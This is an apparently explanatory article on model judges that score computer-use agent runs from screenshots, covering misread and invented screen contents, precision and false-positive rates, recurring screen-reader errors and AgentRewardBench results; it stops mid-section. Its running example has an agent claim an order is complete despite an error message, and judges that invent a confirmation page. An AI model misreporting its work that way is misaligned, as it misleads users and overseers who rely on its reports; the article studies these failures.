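# Misread and invented screen contents in model judges of computer-use agents

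## How a model judges a computer-use run from what was on the screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its interface. It observes a web page, phone screen or desktop, takes an action such as clicking or typing, observes the result, and repeats this until it stops or runs out of steps. Researchers increasingly use a second model, the judge, to decide from the record of the run whether the agent did the job. Most judges are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, and much of their evidence is screenshots. Judges make several kinds of mistakes about these screenshots, including overlooking error messages and sometimes reporting a confirmation that no screenshot shows.

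### One order, from instruction to verdict

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to "buy one 250 g bag of ground decaf coffee and send it to my home address." The agent opens the shop, searches, puts a bag in the basket, goes to the checkout, selects the saved address and clicks "Place order". The page reloads with a red error message above the form: "We could not place your order. Enter a phone number." The agent writes that the order is complete and stops.

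The record of all this is the trajectory. The Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for judges, writes it as

T = {q, o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

where q is the instruction, oᵢ is the observation of the screen at step i, rᵢ is the agent's written reasoning and aᵢ its action. In the coffee run, q is the sentence about decaf, the click on "Place order" is one of the actions, and oₙ is the page with the red line. The judge turns T into a 1 (success) or a 0 (failure), usually with a few sentences of explanation. Here the right answer is 0. A judge that answers 1 has accepted a false success.

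The contents of an "observation" vary by project. *CUARewardBench* uses a single screenshot. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) uses a screenshot plus two text versions of the page, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) pairs every phone screenshot with a text tree of the interface. A judge may also receive only part of the trajectory. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), the evaluator that comes with WebVoyager, a web-agent benchmark, passes GPT-4o at most the last 30 screenshots by default and no action history.

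### Why a model does the judging

A program could settle the coffee case if it could look up the order in the shop's database. Test shops allow something close to this. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) altered a simulated store to generate a unique confirmation code after an order goes through, which a short script can check. Outsiders have no such access to a live shop. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that hand-written checks cover only a handful of curated tasks and cannot be used on old recordings, because no live environment remains to inspect. People can read recordings, but labelling and re-checking 1,019 trajectories took Sun and colleagues roughly 800 hours.

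A coded verifier, where a good one exists, seems to judge runs more accurately than a model does. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared human verdicts on 120 runs with those of a coded verifier and a model judge, both using the same checklist. The verifier agreed with the humans on 113, and the model judge agreed with them on 95. The verifier can read the exact state of the application, while the model judge has to infer it from what was visible on the screen.

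But rule-based checks can be badly written. Lù and colleagues describe a rule that required the exact string "Acadia National Park" and so failed an agent that gave the right park in a full sentence. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that in about a thousand trajectories, a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, disagreed with rule-based checks 71 times. People who re-examined those cases blind sided with the judge more often than with the rule. A model judge is therefore mainly useful where nobody has written a checking program or could write one, though it can occasionally correct a faulty one.

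A judge's verdicts have three main uses. The first is to score and rank agents. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) does this for agents on live phones, with five vision-language models voting on each run. The majority matched expert labels on 92.8% of 666 trajectories. The models can also vote that the environment spoiled a run, and such runs are left out of the success rate. The second use is to filter training data, keeping only the runs that the judge accepts. Ishmam and Marino had a judge screen the demonstrations for their 768 training tasks, and it rejected 11. The third is to serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *SeekJudge* is a judge for this purpose. If a judge used this way accepts a failed run, the agent learns to repeat the behaviour that failed.

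### Three records of the same page

*WebArena* (2023), an early set of test websites for agents, offered each page as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree and as HTML.

The screenshot is a grid of coloured pixels. Someone looking at it sees the heading "Checkout", a line of red text, an empty box with a red border, a filled-in dot beside the home address and a large green button. A viewer has to work out from the wording, colour and position that the red line is an error, because nothing in the file marks it as one.

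The accessibility tree is a structured text list of the interface elements, made for assistive software such as screen readers. The browser first converts the page's markup into an internal tree of objects, the DOM, and then derives the accessibility tree from it. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a page of a reference site for web developers, an entry can have a name, a description, a role (what kind of thing it is) and a state, such as checked or unchecked. *Region4Web* (2026) gives a common way of writing this out for a model, with one indented line per element holding a number, the role, the name and any value. In roughly that style, the checkout would read:

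```
[41] heading "Checkout"
[43] alert
  [44] StaticText "We could not place your order. Enter a phone number."
[47] textbox "Phone number" required, invalid
[52] radio "Home: 12 Mill Lane" checked
[58] button "Place order"
```

HTML is the markup from which the browser builds the page in the first place. A tidy version of the same checkout:

```html
<h1>Checkout</h1>
<div role="alert" class="msg msg-err">
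  We could not place your order. Enter a phone number.
</div>
<div id="done" style="display:none">
  Thank you! Your order is on its way.
</div>
<label for="tel">Phone number</label>
<input id="tel" type="tel" required aria-invalid="true">
<input id="home" type="radio" name="address" checked>
<label for="home">Home: 12 Mill Lane</label>
<button class="btn btn-main">Place order</button>
```

Both text versions label the error with the word "alert", but only because the shop's developer added that label. *Using ARIA role=alert or Live Regions to Identify Errors*, guidance from the web's standards body, W3C, recommends the practice, but developers don't have to follow it. The HTML also contains a thank-you message that the customer never saw, because the shop's code hides it until an order succeeds. Hiding the message also keeps it out of the accessibility tree, but a judge that reads the raw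 HTML still gets it.

Real markup is much longer than this. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) shows a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree, including its "This is a required question" warning. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent built on such trees, but the example is easy to check against any large web form. Vardanyan also acknowledges that many sites have unlabelled buttons and stray help text, which leave the tree incomplete or out of order.

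Screenshots are still the usual record, largely because they are always available. *OS-Omni* (2026), a desktop, mobile and web benchmark, supports trees and combined input but uses only screenshots for its main results because not every application exposes clean structured data about its interface.

### How a screenshot enters the model

If a screenshot exceeds a vision-language model's size limits, software first shrinks it. A component called the vision encoder then cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model converts these lists into tokens, the units a language model takes as input, and processes them alongside the text tokens.

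In the last step for one family of open models, a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring patch features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Patches are 16 pixels wide, so each token covers a 32 × 32 pixel square, and *VTCBench* (2025) accordingly counts 784 tokens for an 896 × 896 image. On a checkout page, a square that size might hold two or three characters of body text, or a ticked checkbox.

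How much the first step shrinks the screenshot depends on the model and its settings. Under the limits in Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models before version 4.7 reduce a 1920 × 1080 screenshot to 1456 × 819, so letters 12 pixels high become about 9 pixels high. Later Claude models keep that screenshot at full size but shrink a 3840 × 2160 one by about a third in each direction. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends the "original" setting for computer use, which keeps any normal screenshot at full size. The "low" setting fits the screenshot into a 512-pixel square, which reduces the same 12-pixel letters to about 3 pixels. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) points out that InternVL3 and Gemma-3 resize every image to one fixed internal resolution, so the extra detail in a larger screenshot is lost before the encoder starts.

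People shrink the screenshots they give a judge mostly to save money. At full size, a 1920 × 1080 screenshot takes 2,691 tokens on the newer Claude models, and the longest runs in *OSReward* go to 100 steps, so one verdict would take about 269,000 image tokens. At the older models' per-image limit, it would take 156,000. The person who sets up a judge can shrink the images, drop some of them or pay for the full set at full size.

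By default, the model also gets no notice when resizing removes detail from an image. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide, developers can turn on an option that returns an error instead of silently resizing the image. Otherwise, the model receives a slightly less detailed image and describes it as fluently as it would a sharp one.

### Four ways to get the screen wrong

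The coffee run can illustrate each of the errors that matter here, with a small change to the story each time.

The last screenshot shows the checkout form with its red line, but the judge writes that "a confirmation page with an order number appears at the end". The judge invented this page, which appears nowhere in the trajectory.

A judge can miss an error dialog. Suppose a shop refuses an order and shows a box in the middle of the screen that reads "Card declined". The judge correctly describes every field in the form behind the box, but leaves out the box and accepts the run.

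Small text can become unreadable when a screenshot is resized, and the judge may then report what it expects to see. For example, an agent is told to pick a 250 g bag but picks the 1 kg bag. The weight appears only in small grey type under the photograph, which is illegible after resizing. The judge reports 250 g, the number in the instruction.

A judge model can confuse similar elements on the screen. Suppose two green buttons, "Save order" and "Place order", sit side by side. The agent clicks "Save order", but the judge mistakes it for "Place order" and concludes that the purchase went through.

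The dialog, the weight and the button were all on the screen, so those three errors are misreads. The confirmation page never appeared on any screen, so it is invented screen content. In all four examples the judge accepts a failed run, but a misread can also make it reject a successful one, as when it reads "250 g" as "750 g" in a correct order.

A judge can also read a screen correctly and then reason badly about it, which is a different kind of error. It might quote the red line word for word, note that the shop requires a phone number, and still return a 1 on the grounds that the agent did everything the user had asked. *CUARewardBench* counts visual errors and reasoning errors separately, and describes a real reasoning error in which an agent had correctly set a spreadsheet's decimal separator to a comma. The judge first acknowledged the setting, then argued against its own correct conclusion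 and rejected it. The distinction matters in practice because a sharper image may fix a misreading but won't fix bad reasoning.

It is often hard to tell from the judge's explanation which of the two happened. Lù and colleagues report a task to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the product. They classify this as missed details of the instruction. The judge's sentence would fit equally well if it had invented the purchase or taken the agent's cheerful closing message as proof.

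Even an accurate reading of the screen would miss some failures. *VeriCUA* (2026) notes that a run can look successful while the edits remain unsaved, or after an operation has failed without any visible warning. A judge that accepts such a run is wrong, but it hasn't misread or invented anything on the screen.

### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

To measure a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that they trust, usually from people. Each run then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, successes that the judge accepts), false positives (FP, failures that it accepts), true negatives (TN, failures that it rejects) and false negatives (FN, successes that it rejects). Three ratios do most of the work:

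- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly successful runs that the judge accepts;
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly failed runs that the judge accepts.

Some papers give specificity in place of the last one; it is 1 minus the false-positive rate.

Lù and colleagues put precision first. If the accepted runs become training data, every false positive is a failed run that the agent then imitates, while a false negative only wastes a good example. The trouble with precision is that it depends on the agent as well as on the judge. Take a judge with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, and give it 100 runs. If half of them succeeded, it accepts 40 of the 50 successes and 10 of the 50 failures, so its precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If only a fifth succeeded, it accepts 16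 of the 20 successes and 16 of the 80 failures, and precision falls to 50%. In general, with recall R, false-positive rate F and a share s of runs that succeed,

precision = R·s / (R·s + F·(1 − s)).

| True successes in 100 runs | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Success rate by the judge's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 50% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 32% |
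| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% | 23% |

The judge is equally good in every row. To get back to 80% precision when a fifth of the runs succeed, it would have to accept no more than 4 of the 80 failures, a false-positive rate of 5%.

These shares are realistic. According to the expert labels of Lù and colleagues, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 55.1% of its runs on WebArena and in 18.4% on WorkArena++, a harder set of office tasks. Test sets for judges tend to be fairly balanced, with successes making up 51% of the trajectories in *CUARewardBench* and 43% in *OSReward*. Precision measured on such sets will therefore overstate how precise a judge is when it is used with a weak agent or on hard tasks.

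The last column of the table matters for rankings. Two agents with true success rates of 50% and 20% are scored at 50% and 32%, which keeps them in the right order but cuts the gap from 30 points to 18. The order is reliable only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both agents, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. In *OSReward*, failed runs are markedly longer than successful ones, and Sun and colleagues observe that length itself makes a run harder to verify. The judge may well be less reliable on an agent that takes 80 steps to fail than on one that fails in ten.

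## A screen reader that misreads the same elements again and again

Running a judge three times and taking the majority verdict can correct misreads, such as an overlooked error message, only if they are random. For at least one small model, they mostly aren't. The evidence comes from an agent's screen reader, not from a judge. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) had a vision-language model list what was on phone screenshots, then compared its lists with the true ones.

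### From screenshots to lists

MobileGym is a test platform that runs imitations of Chinese-language phone apps, including WeChat, Alipay and a clock, in a browser. Because the browser draws each screen from code, a program can list the visible elements, one per line, with each one's role, text or icon name, state, colour and position. The program leaves out anything hidden, so the list would not include a thank-you message that the customer never saw.

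The reader was Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, which received each screenshot at half its width and height. The agent, a language model, never saw the screenshots and chose its actions from the reader's list. After each attempt, or episode, a program checked whether the task was complete. The tasks were new versions of 29 kinds the agent had practised, such as deleting an alarm.

With the true lists, the agent completed 87.5% of the tasks. With the reader's lists, it completed 43.0%.

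Misreads explain only part of that drop. The reader also listed the elements in a different order from the one the agent had practised with. In a simulation with an earlier version of the agent, the change in order alone lowered success by 21.8 points, and adding the misreads lowered it by another 30.4. Xu and Wang also wanted a gap to study, so their rule for choosing a reader required one that lowered a scripted agent's success by at least 15 points. They disclose that the rule led them to this lightweight configuration only after they had revised their scoring and timing. Success was still only 48.9% with a somewhat better reader, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from the same family that is twice the size and was given full-size screenshots.

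### Mostly omissions

On a separate set of 1,007 screenshots, the screen reader got 9,885 of 38,579 elements wrong, about one in four. It left out 8,514, gave the wrong text for 1,297, and gave the wrong state, such as "off" for a switch that was on, for 74.

Omissions are hard to spot because nothing in the output looks wrong. A description of the coffee checkout that leaves out the "Card declined" box reads as well as a complete one.

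The reader also added elements, and about 17% of those it listed matched nothing on the screen. These include repeats, fragments and near-spellings of text that was there, so 17% is not the rate at which it invented content.

An average error rate may be a poor guide to how often a reader gets the element that decides a verdict wrong. These screens held about 38 elements each, and a judge may need only one of them. The reader missed 22.1% of all elements but only 6.4% of those the agent had to click or type into. Xu and Wang also trained a reader on deliberately incomplete lists. It missed only 11.6% of all elements but 22.5% of those the agent needed, and the agent's success fell to 22.1%. A judge needs different elements from the agent, such as the red error line, the order status or the small grey weight under the photograph, and nobody counted how often the reader misses those.

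### The recurrence test

To test whether the errors were random, Xu and Wang took every element that the reader misread in one episode and looked for an element in another episode with the same app, role, text, icon name, state and approximate position. The reader misread the matching element in 73.2% of cases. If errors had occurred independently at the same overall rate, the figure would have been 30.9%.

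| Reader | Misread again | If errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, with some randomness in its output | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, full-size screenshots | 77.7% | 24.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.7% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, real Android apps | 58.3% | 34.8% |

The InternVL row is weaker evidence than it looks. That model missed most elements under this prompt, so even independent errors would often have occurred on the same element twice. The 12-point margin is also below the 20 points that Xu and Wang set in advance. The evidence for recurring misreads therefore comes mainly from one family of models.

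Within that family, 93.2% of the 4B reader's errors on new tasks fell on elements it had already misread in earlier screenshots, although those elements made up only 36% of what it read. When the reader got the same piece of text wrong in two episodes, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% for simulated errors drawn anew in each episode.

Part of the repetition must come from MobileGym drawing a given screen identically every time and the reader normally picking its most likely output. But the errors also recurred when the reader's output had some randomness, and on screenshots from real Android apps, where screens repeat less exactly. The answer key for the Android screenshots came from accessibility trees and was rougher. With more lenient scoring, the margin there shrinks from 23.5 points to 20.3. Even if identical images explained all of the repetition, it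 would still be a problem for voting, because a judge that votes three times looks at exactly the same screenshots each time.

### What this would do to a vote

Suppose a single reading gets the decisive element wrong with probability 0.3. If three readings err independently, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If each reading of an element is wrong 30% of the time and the errors are independent, taking the majority of three readings lowers the error rate to 21.6%, and more readings would lower it further. But if all three readings make the same errors, the error rate stays at 30%.

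The measured recurrence lies between these extremes. In a made-up example, a fifth of the elements are always misread, and the rest are misread independently one time in eight. The overall error rate is again 30%, and an element misread once is misread again about 71% of the time, close to what Xu and Wang found.

| Readings | All errors independent | A fifth of elements always misread | All errors shared |
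| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 30% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 20.2% | 30% |

With three readings, the vote's error rate is only slightly higher under the mixture than under independent errors. With nine, the error rate under the mixture has levelled off at 20%, and more readings won't lower it.

A misreading is also harder to notice when it is repeated in the same words, because the repetition looks like confirmation. If three readings of a smudged weight came out as 250 g, 280 g and 750 g, someone could at least see that there was a problem.

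All of this is inferred from an agent's screen reader and may not hold for a judge. The reader had to list everything on the screen, while a judge has a question to answer and might look more closely at the relevant part. A panel of different models might also do better than one model asked repeatedly, but only to the extent that they misread different elements. Xu and Wang did not check whether the Qwen and InternVL readers missed the same elements, and different judges can also agree for reasons unrelated to what is on the screen.

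### Finding the right control

Confusing "Save order" with "Place order" is a different problem from leaving a button out. The nearest test of this confusion is *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026), which asked models to click on the control that a short instruction describes. Its 994 instructions come in pairs that share a screenshot and a reference element, but one asks, for example, for the icon to the left of that element and the other for the icon to the right. A model that always clicks the most prominent icon gets one instruction right and the other wrong.

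These pairs test seven relations of position and layout rather than resemblance itself. Jahin and Parvez leave swapping icons for look-alikes to future work. But position often distinguishes similar icons in a row.

The best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked inside the right element 31% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B. People were right on 96.9% of a checked subset, but they had an easier task because they only chose between two boxes. Jahin and Parvez queried the commercial models in May 2026, so the results don't include newer ones.

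Whether the models aimed at the wrong element or narrowly missed the right one depends on the screenshots. On the 290 items from real desktop software, 96% of all clicks landed outside both the right element and its counterpart in the pair. Jahin and Parvez also tried giving credit for any click within two target diagonals of the target's centre, which is about 90 pixels for a square target of typical size on a 1920 × 1080 screen. With this allowance, the seven models they report results for still scored between 3% and 23% on the desktop items, which Jahin and Parvez interpret as picking the wrong element. On their computer-drawn screens, the same allowance raised scores to between 62% and 76%, so most of those errors were near misses.

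The models seem to have more trouble finding the element than understanding the words. On the checked subset, when Claude Opus 4.7 clicked on either member of a pair, it chose the right one 60 times out of 62. When Jahin and Parvez drew numbered marks on the two candidates and asked for a number, GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, although Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 9 points. The exceptions were two relations, "inside or outside a panel" and "visible or covered", for which clicks that landed on a candidate were right only about 55% of the time across all models, statistically no better than chance. Those items were all computer-drawn, but a judge needs a similar skill to notice a dialog covering a form.

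A judge has the reverse task of working out what the agent has already clicked. Drawing a mark where the click landed might help for the same reason the numbered marks did, though Jahin and Parvez did not test this.

In *One Forward Beats Two*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined where Qwen3-VL-4B, the model that Xu and Wang used as their reader, loses the target's location. The model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, they found the part of the screenshot that responded most strongly to the instruction and checked whether it covered the target. It covered the target up to 69.0% of the time in the middle layers, but only 14.0% of the time in the last layer.

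Some decline is unsurprising, since the last layers have to produce coordinates. So Liu and colleagues also strengthened the model's attention to the region it had found. Clicking accuracy rose by up to 2.2 points, while strengthening attention to randomly chosen regions had little effect or lowered accuracy. This is decent evidence that the model sometimes finds the right place and then loses it, though the small gain suggests that this is far from the whole explanation.

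### Writing what ought to be there

A vision-language model produces its answer with a language model, which has learned from text which words tend to go together. This usually helps the model read a screen, but makes it less accurate when the screen shows something unlikely.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested whether models copy misspelled text or correct it. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text, printed the altered text clearly, and asked 15 systems to copy out each page. A model shown "prbolem" will often write "problem". Restoring the original word accounted for 31% of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors on scrambled English words and 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Gemini-3-Flash never did this, and neither did two traditional text-recognition programs, which work character by character.

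These are shares of the errors, not of all the words. In a simpler test, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters swapped in. It restored no words made of random letters, presumably because there was no real word to restore. For scrambled words, the rate was 8% to 10% at four to six letters and zero at eight or more.

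The model sometimes output the real word in place of a scrambled one, and this was more likely when its internal representations of the two were similar. Inattention does not seem to be the cause, because in several early and late layers the model gave the scrambled word more attention than the intact one.

The damage also spread. With 5% of the characters scrambled, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%.

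*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-OCR, a text-reading model, turned "ayreadl" into "already", a harmless repair. More worryingly, it turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected", a word that was not on the page in any form. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) found a similar problem with text in photographs, where models that read meaningful words accurately failed when meaningless ones replaced them.

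Lee and colleagues also saw Qwen3-VL-4B answer with a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. When asked for the highlighted word "Leonardo" in an article about disruptive innovation, it answered "innovation" for every damaged version of the word. They attribute such answers to the damage, but 2.8% of the model's answers were wrong in this way even when the highlighted word was intact, compared with about 4% when it was damaged. The model may therefore often have failed to find the highlight.

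It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a judge. Most text on a shop page is correctly spelled, and Qwen3-VL-4B got only 0.3% of words wrong when copying clean English pages. Lee and colleagues also didn't alter numbers, so their results don't cover the 1 kg weight that was reported as 250 g. But a judge's prompt contains the instruction, which gives it a stronger cue about what the page should say than any of these models had. If a model sometimes replaces a clearly printed word with a plausible one, a judge could well use the instruction to fill in a weight that resizing has blurred. This is a guess about the mechanism, and none of these experiments tested it.

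When text really is illegible, the model should leave it out instead. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) built a test from degraded documents and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for declining to answer where the text was unclear. The trained model beat GPT-4o by about 28 points on answers free of invented text.

Models can also invent whole interface elements. In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted the mistakes of screen-operating agents into eight types, one of which is an element that does not exist. They also had vision-language models classify the mistakes and compared the results with expert labels. Gemini-3 named a correct type in 81% of cases, Seed-1.8 in 69% and Qwen3-VL in 60%. So even a model whose only task is to identify another model's screen errors gets many of them wrong.

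Telling a model not to correct anything helps a little. Lee and colleagues roughly halved the extra errors that scrambling caused in Qwen3-VL-4B with such a prompt, but the model's error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. Xu and Wang had already instructed their reader not to complete or rewrite any text.

### Training the reader on the true lists

If a screen reader keeps making the same mistakes, training it on the correct answers for those screens should fix many of them. Xu and Wang fine-tuned their reader on about 2,000 screenshots paired with correct lists of their elements, which took 93 minutes on one graphics processor. The share of misread elements fell from 25.6% to 1.6%, and the agent's success rate rose from 43.0% to 80.9%. Training the agent itself on about the same number of screenshots, with the reader unchanged, gave a success rate of 55.6%.

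The training did not change the vision encoder, yet misreads fell from 27.0% to 2.9% on screens whose contents had not appeared in the training lists. Most of the detail must therefore have been reaching the language model even at half size, and the language model had been failing to report it.

The 80.9% figure somewhat overstates the method's performance because it comes from the best of three training runs. The other two gave 76.3% and 73.9%. More than a third of the test screens were also exact copies of training screenshots. A lookup table achieved 70% of the gain by returning the stored list for those copies and the old reader's list, in tidier order, for the other screens.

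The bigger limit is that the benefit hardly carries over to new apps. Xu and Wang trained one reader without WeChat screenshots and another without clock app screenshots, then tested each on the app it had not seen. Misreads fell from 26.3% to 7.6%, but the agent did no better. It completed 70.4% of the tasks, compared with 73.6% with the untrained reader and 94.0% with a reader trained on all the apps. The remaining errors may have involved elements the tasks needed, but Xu and Wang did not check. On real Android apps, the same training lowered misreads only from 36.7% to 27.5%, and it did not lower them at all for apps with no screenshots in the training set.

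A company that judges runs in its own software could probably collect the screenshots it needs. Someone who judges agents on arbitrary live websites would need labelled examples from many sites, and the labels would usually have to come from accessibility trees, which often omit elements. A reader trained on those labels learns to omit elements too. When Xu and Wang randomly deleted a quarter of the elements from the training lists, the agent using the resulting reader succeeded 22.1% of the time, about half its success rate before the reader was trained.

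## AgentRewardBench: one judge given screenshots, page text, both or neither

In April 2025, Lù and colleagues tested whether page text could help judges that misread screenshots. They gave the same judge the last page of each run as a screenshot, as text (an accessibility tree), as both, or not at all, and its accuracy barely changed.

### The 70% ceiling

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs by four web agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks come from five sets. WebArena has its own shop, forum, map and similar sites. *VisualWebArena* (2024) adds tasks that depend on pictures, such as buying the television with the widest bezel. AssistantBench tasks use live websites. WorkArena and WorkArena++ consist of office tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and personnel.

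Six experts labelled the runs from the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning, and could open the site itself when these weren't enough. A second expert relabelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first label 89.3% of the time. The main results cover 1,106 of the runs, of which 295 succeeded and 811 failed, judging by the published success rates.

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. GPT-4o came closest, with 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall when it read the accessibility tree. The task sets' own rule-based checks had higher precision (83.8%) but accepted only 55.9% of the true successes. Lù and colleagues consider a judge of very limited use for selecting training data if about 30% of the runs it accepts are failures.

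The low precision is partly due to the agents, though, since only 27% of their runs succeeded. By the published figures, the GPT-4o judge accepted about 106 of the 811 failed runs, a false-positive rate of 13%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be 86% if half the runs had succeeded. The judge models are also well behind current ones, so 70% should not be taken as the upper limit for judges in general.

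### What the last page added

The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model. In all four versions, it received the goal and a list of the agent's steps, each with the page address, the action and the agent's reasoning. Only the view of the last page varied. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| View of the last page | Precision | Recall | Successes accepted (of 295) | Failures accepted (of 811) | Correct verdicts |
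| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 231 | 127 | 82.7% |
| Tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 254 | 159 | 81.9% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 241 | 147 | 81.8% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 218 | 141 | 80.3% |

With no view of the page at all, the judge was right about 888 runs. With the screenshot, the best of the four versions, it was right about 915. So the most useful view of the last page corrected a net 27 verdicts out of 1,106. (Rejecting every run would have been right 73% of the time.)

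Compared with seeing no page, seeing the tree led the judge to accept 36 more successes but also 18 more failures. Seeing the screenshot instead led it to accept 13 more successes and 14 fewer failures.

The page may have added so little partly because the list of steps already reveals a lot about whether a run succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* sorted all 1,302 runs by how they ended. The agent ran out of steps in 707 runs, and the experts labelled 663 of those as failures. The agent ended the other 595 runs itself, and 312 of those succeeded. A rule that accepts every run the agent ended itself and rejects the rest would therefore have a precision of 52% and a recall of 88% without using any page content.

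That is about as good as NNetNav, an older judge in the comparison, which had a precision of 52.5% and a recall of 82.4% on the test runs. NNetNav uses one model to summarise how the accessibility tree changed at every step, and another to rate the run from those summaries. This covers far more of the run than the last page alone, so more page text does not guarantee a better verdict.

### Whether extra information distracts the judge

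Lù and colleagues were surprised that the judge did worse with both the tree and the screenshot than with the screenshot alone. They suggest that the additional information distracts the judge.

The success verdicts support this only weakly. With both inputs, the judge accepted 10 more successes and 20 more failures than with the screenshot alone, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 70.8 to 70.6. Even if those 30 verdicts were the only ones that changed, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur by chance about one time in ten. If other verdicts changed and cancelled out, the evidence is weaker still. Precision and recall with both inputs also lie between the values for the tree alone and the screenshot alone, as one would expect from a judge that sometimes relies on the tree and sometimes on the screenshot.

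The judge's answers to a different question provide better evidence for distraction. Lù and colleagues also asked the judge whether the agent had repeated actions without making progress. A judge can usually answer this from the list of steps, which was the same in all four versions.

| View of the last page | Share of repetitive runs that the judge found | Share of its reports that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
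| Neither | 59.1% | 78.1% |
| Tree only | 46.4% | 78.6% |
| Screenshot only | 18.5% | 92.3% |
| Both | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Here, adding a page that hardly bears on the question made the judge miss many more cases. The screenshot caused most of the additional misses. It may have drawn the judge's attention away from the list of steps, or it may only have raised the judge's threshold for reporting a problem, since the judge's reports were more often right.

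The effect may be limited to small models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found at least 94% of the repetitive runs when given either a tree or a screenshot, but Lù and colleagues didn't report these models' results with both inputs or neither.

### Trees and screenshots with other models

Four models judged the runs once with the tree and once with the screenshot. (Llama 3.3 reads only text, so it had only the tree.)

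| Judge model | Precision / recall, tree | Precision / recall, screenshot | Precision on *VisualWebArena*, tree | Precision on *VisualWebArena*, screenshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% / 81.6% | 69.4% / 76.3% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% / 83.1% | 68.1% / 80.3% | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% / 86.1% | 64.5% / 78.3% | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% / 89.8% | 64.5% / 86.1% | 59.3% | 58.5% |

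All four accepted more of the true successes with the tree. Precision differed by at most three points, and the difference was not always in the same direction.

The last two columns are surprising because only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had higher precision with the screenshot on tasks that depend on pictures, where seeing the screen should be a clear advantage. Claude accepted 32 of the 197 failed runs with the screenshot and 39 without it. GPT-4o accepted 42 with it and 40 without it.

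Agents do seem to benefit from images on these tasks. In *VisualWebArena*'s own tests, an agent built on GPT-4V, which could see the pages, completed 16.4% of the tasks, while a GPT-4 agent that read captions of the pictures completed 12.8%. The most likely reason judges gained less is that they saw only the last page. When an agent has to find the television with the widest bezel, for example, the last page may show only the one it picked.

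A comparison of two older judges, both versions of Agent Eval Refine using GPT-4o in this test, gives a similar result. One receives the last screenshot, and the other receives a model-written caption of it. Overall they were nearly tied, with a precision of 67.6% for the screenshot version and 67.7% for the caption version, and recalls of 71.5% and 71.9%.

The two versions tied overall, but their results differed between task sets. The screenshot version did better on the picture tasks, where it accepted 63 of the 79 successes and 40 failures, while the caption version accepted 56 successes and 44 failures. The caption version did better on WorkArena++, where it accepted 22 of the 52 successes, compared with 16 for the screenshot version, and each accepted 11 failures. ServiceNow's pages are full of forms and lists, so writing out their contents first may have helped, though the numbers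 are small enough that the difference could be luck.

### Three false successes

Lù and colleagues describe several wrong verdicts by a GPT-4o judge. It looks like a screenshot would have prevented three of them, but it's less clear that the last screenshot would have.

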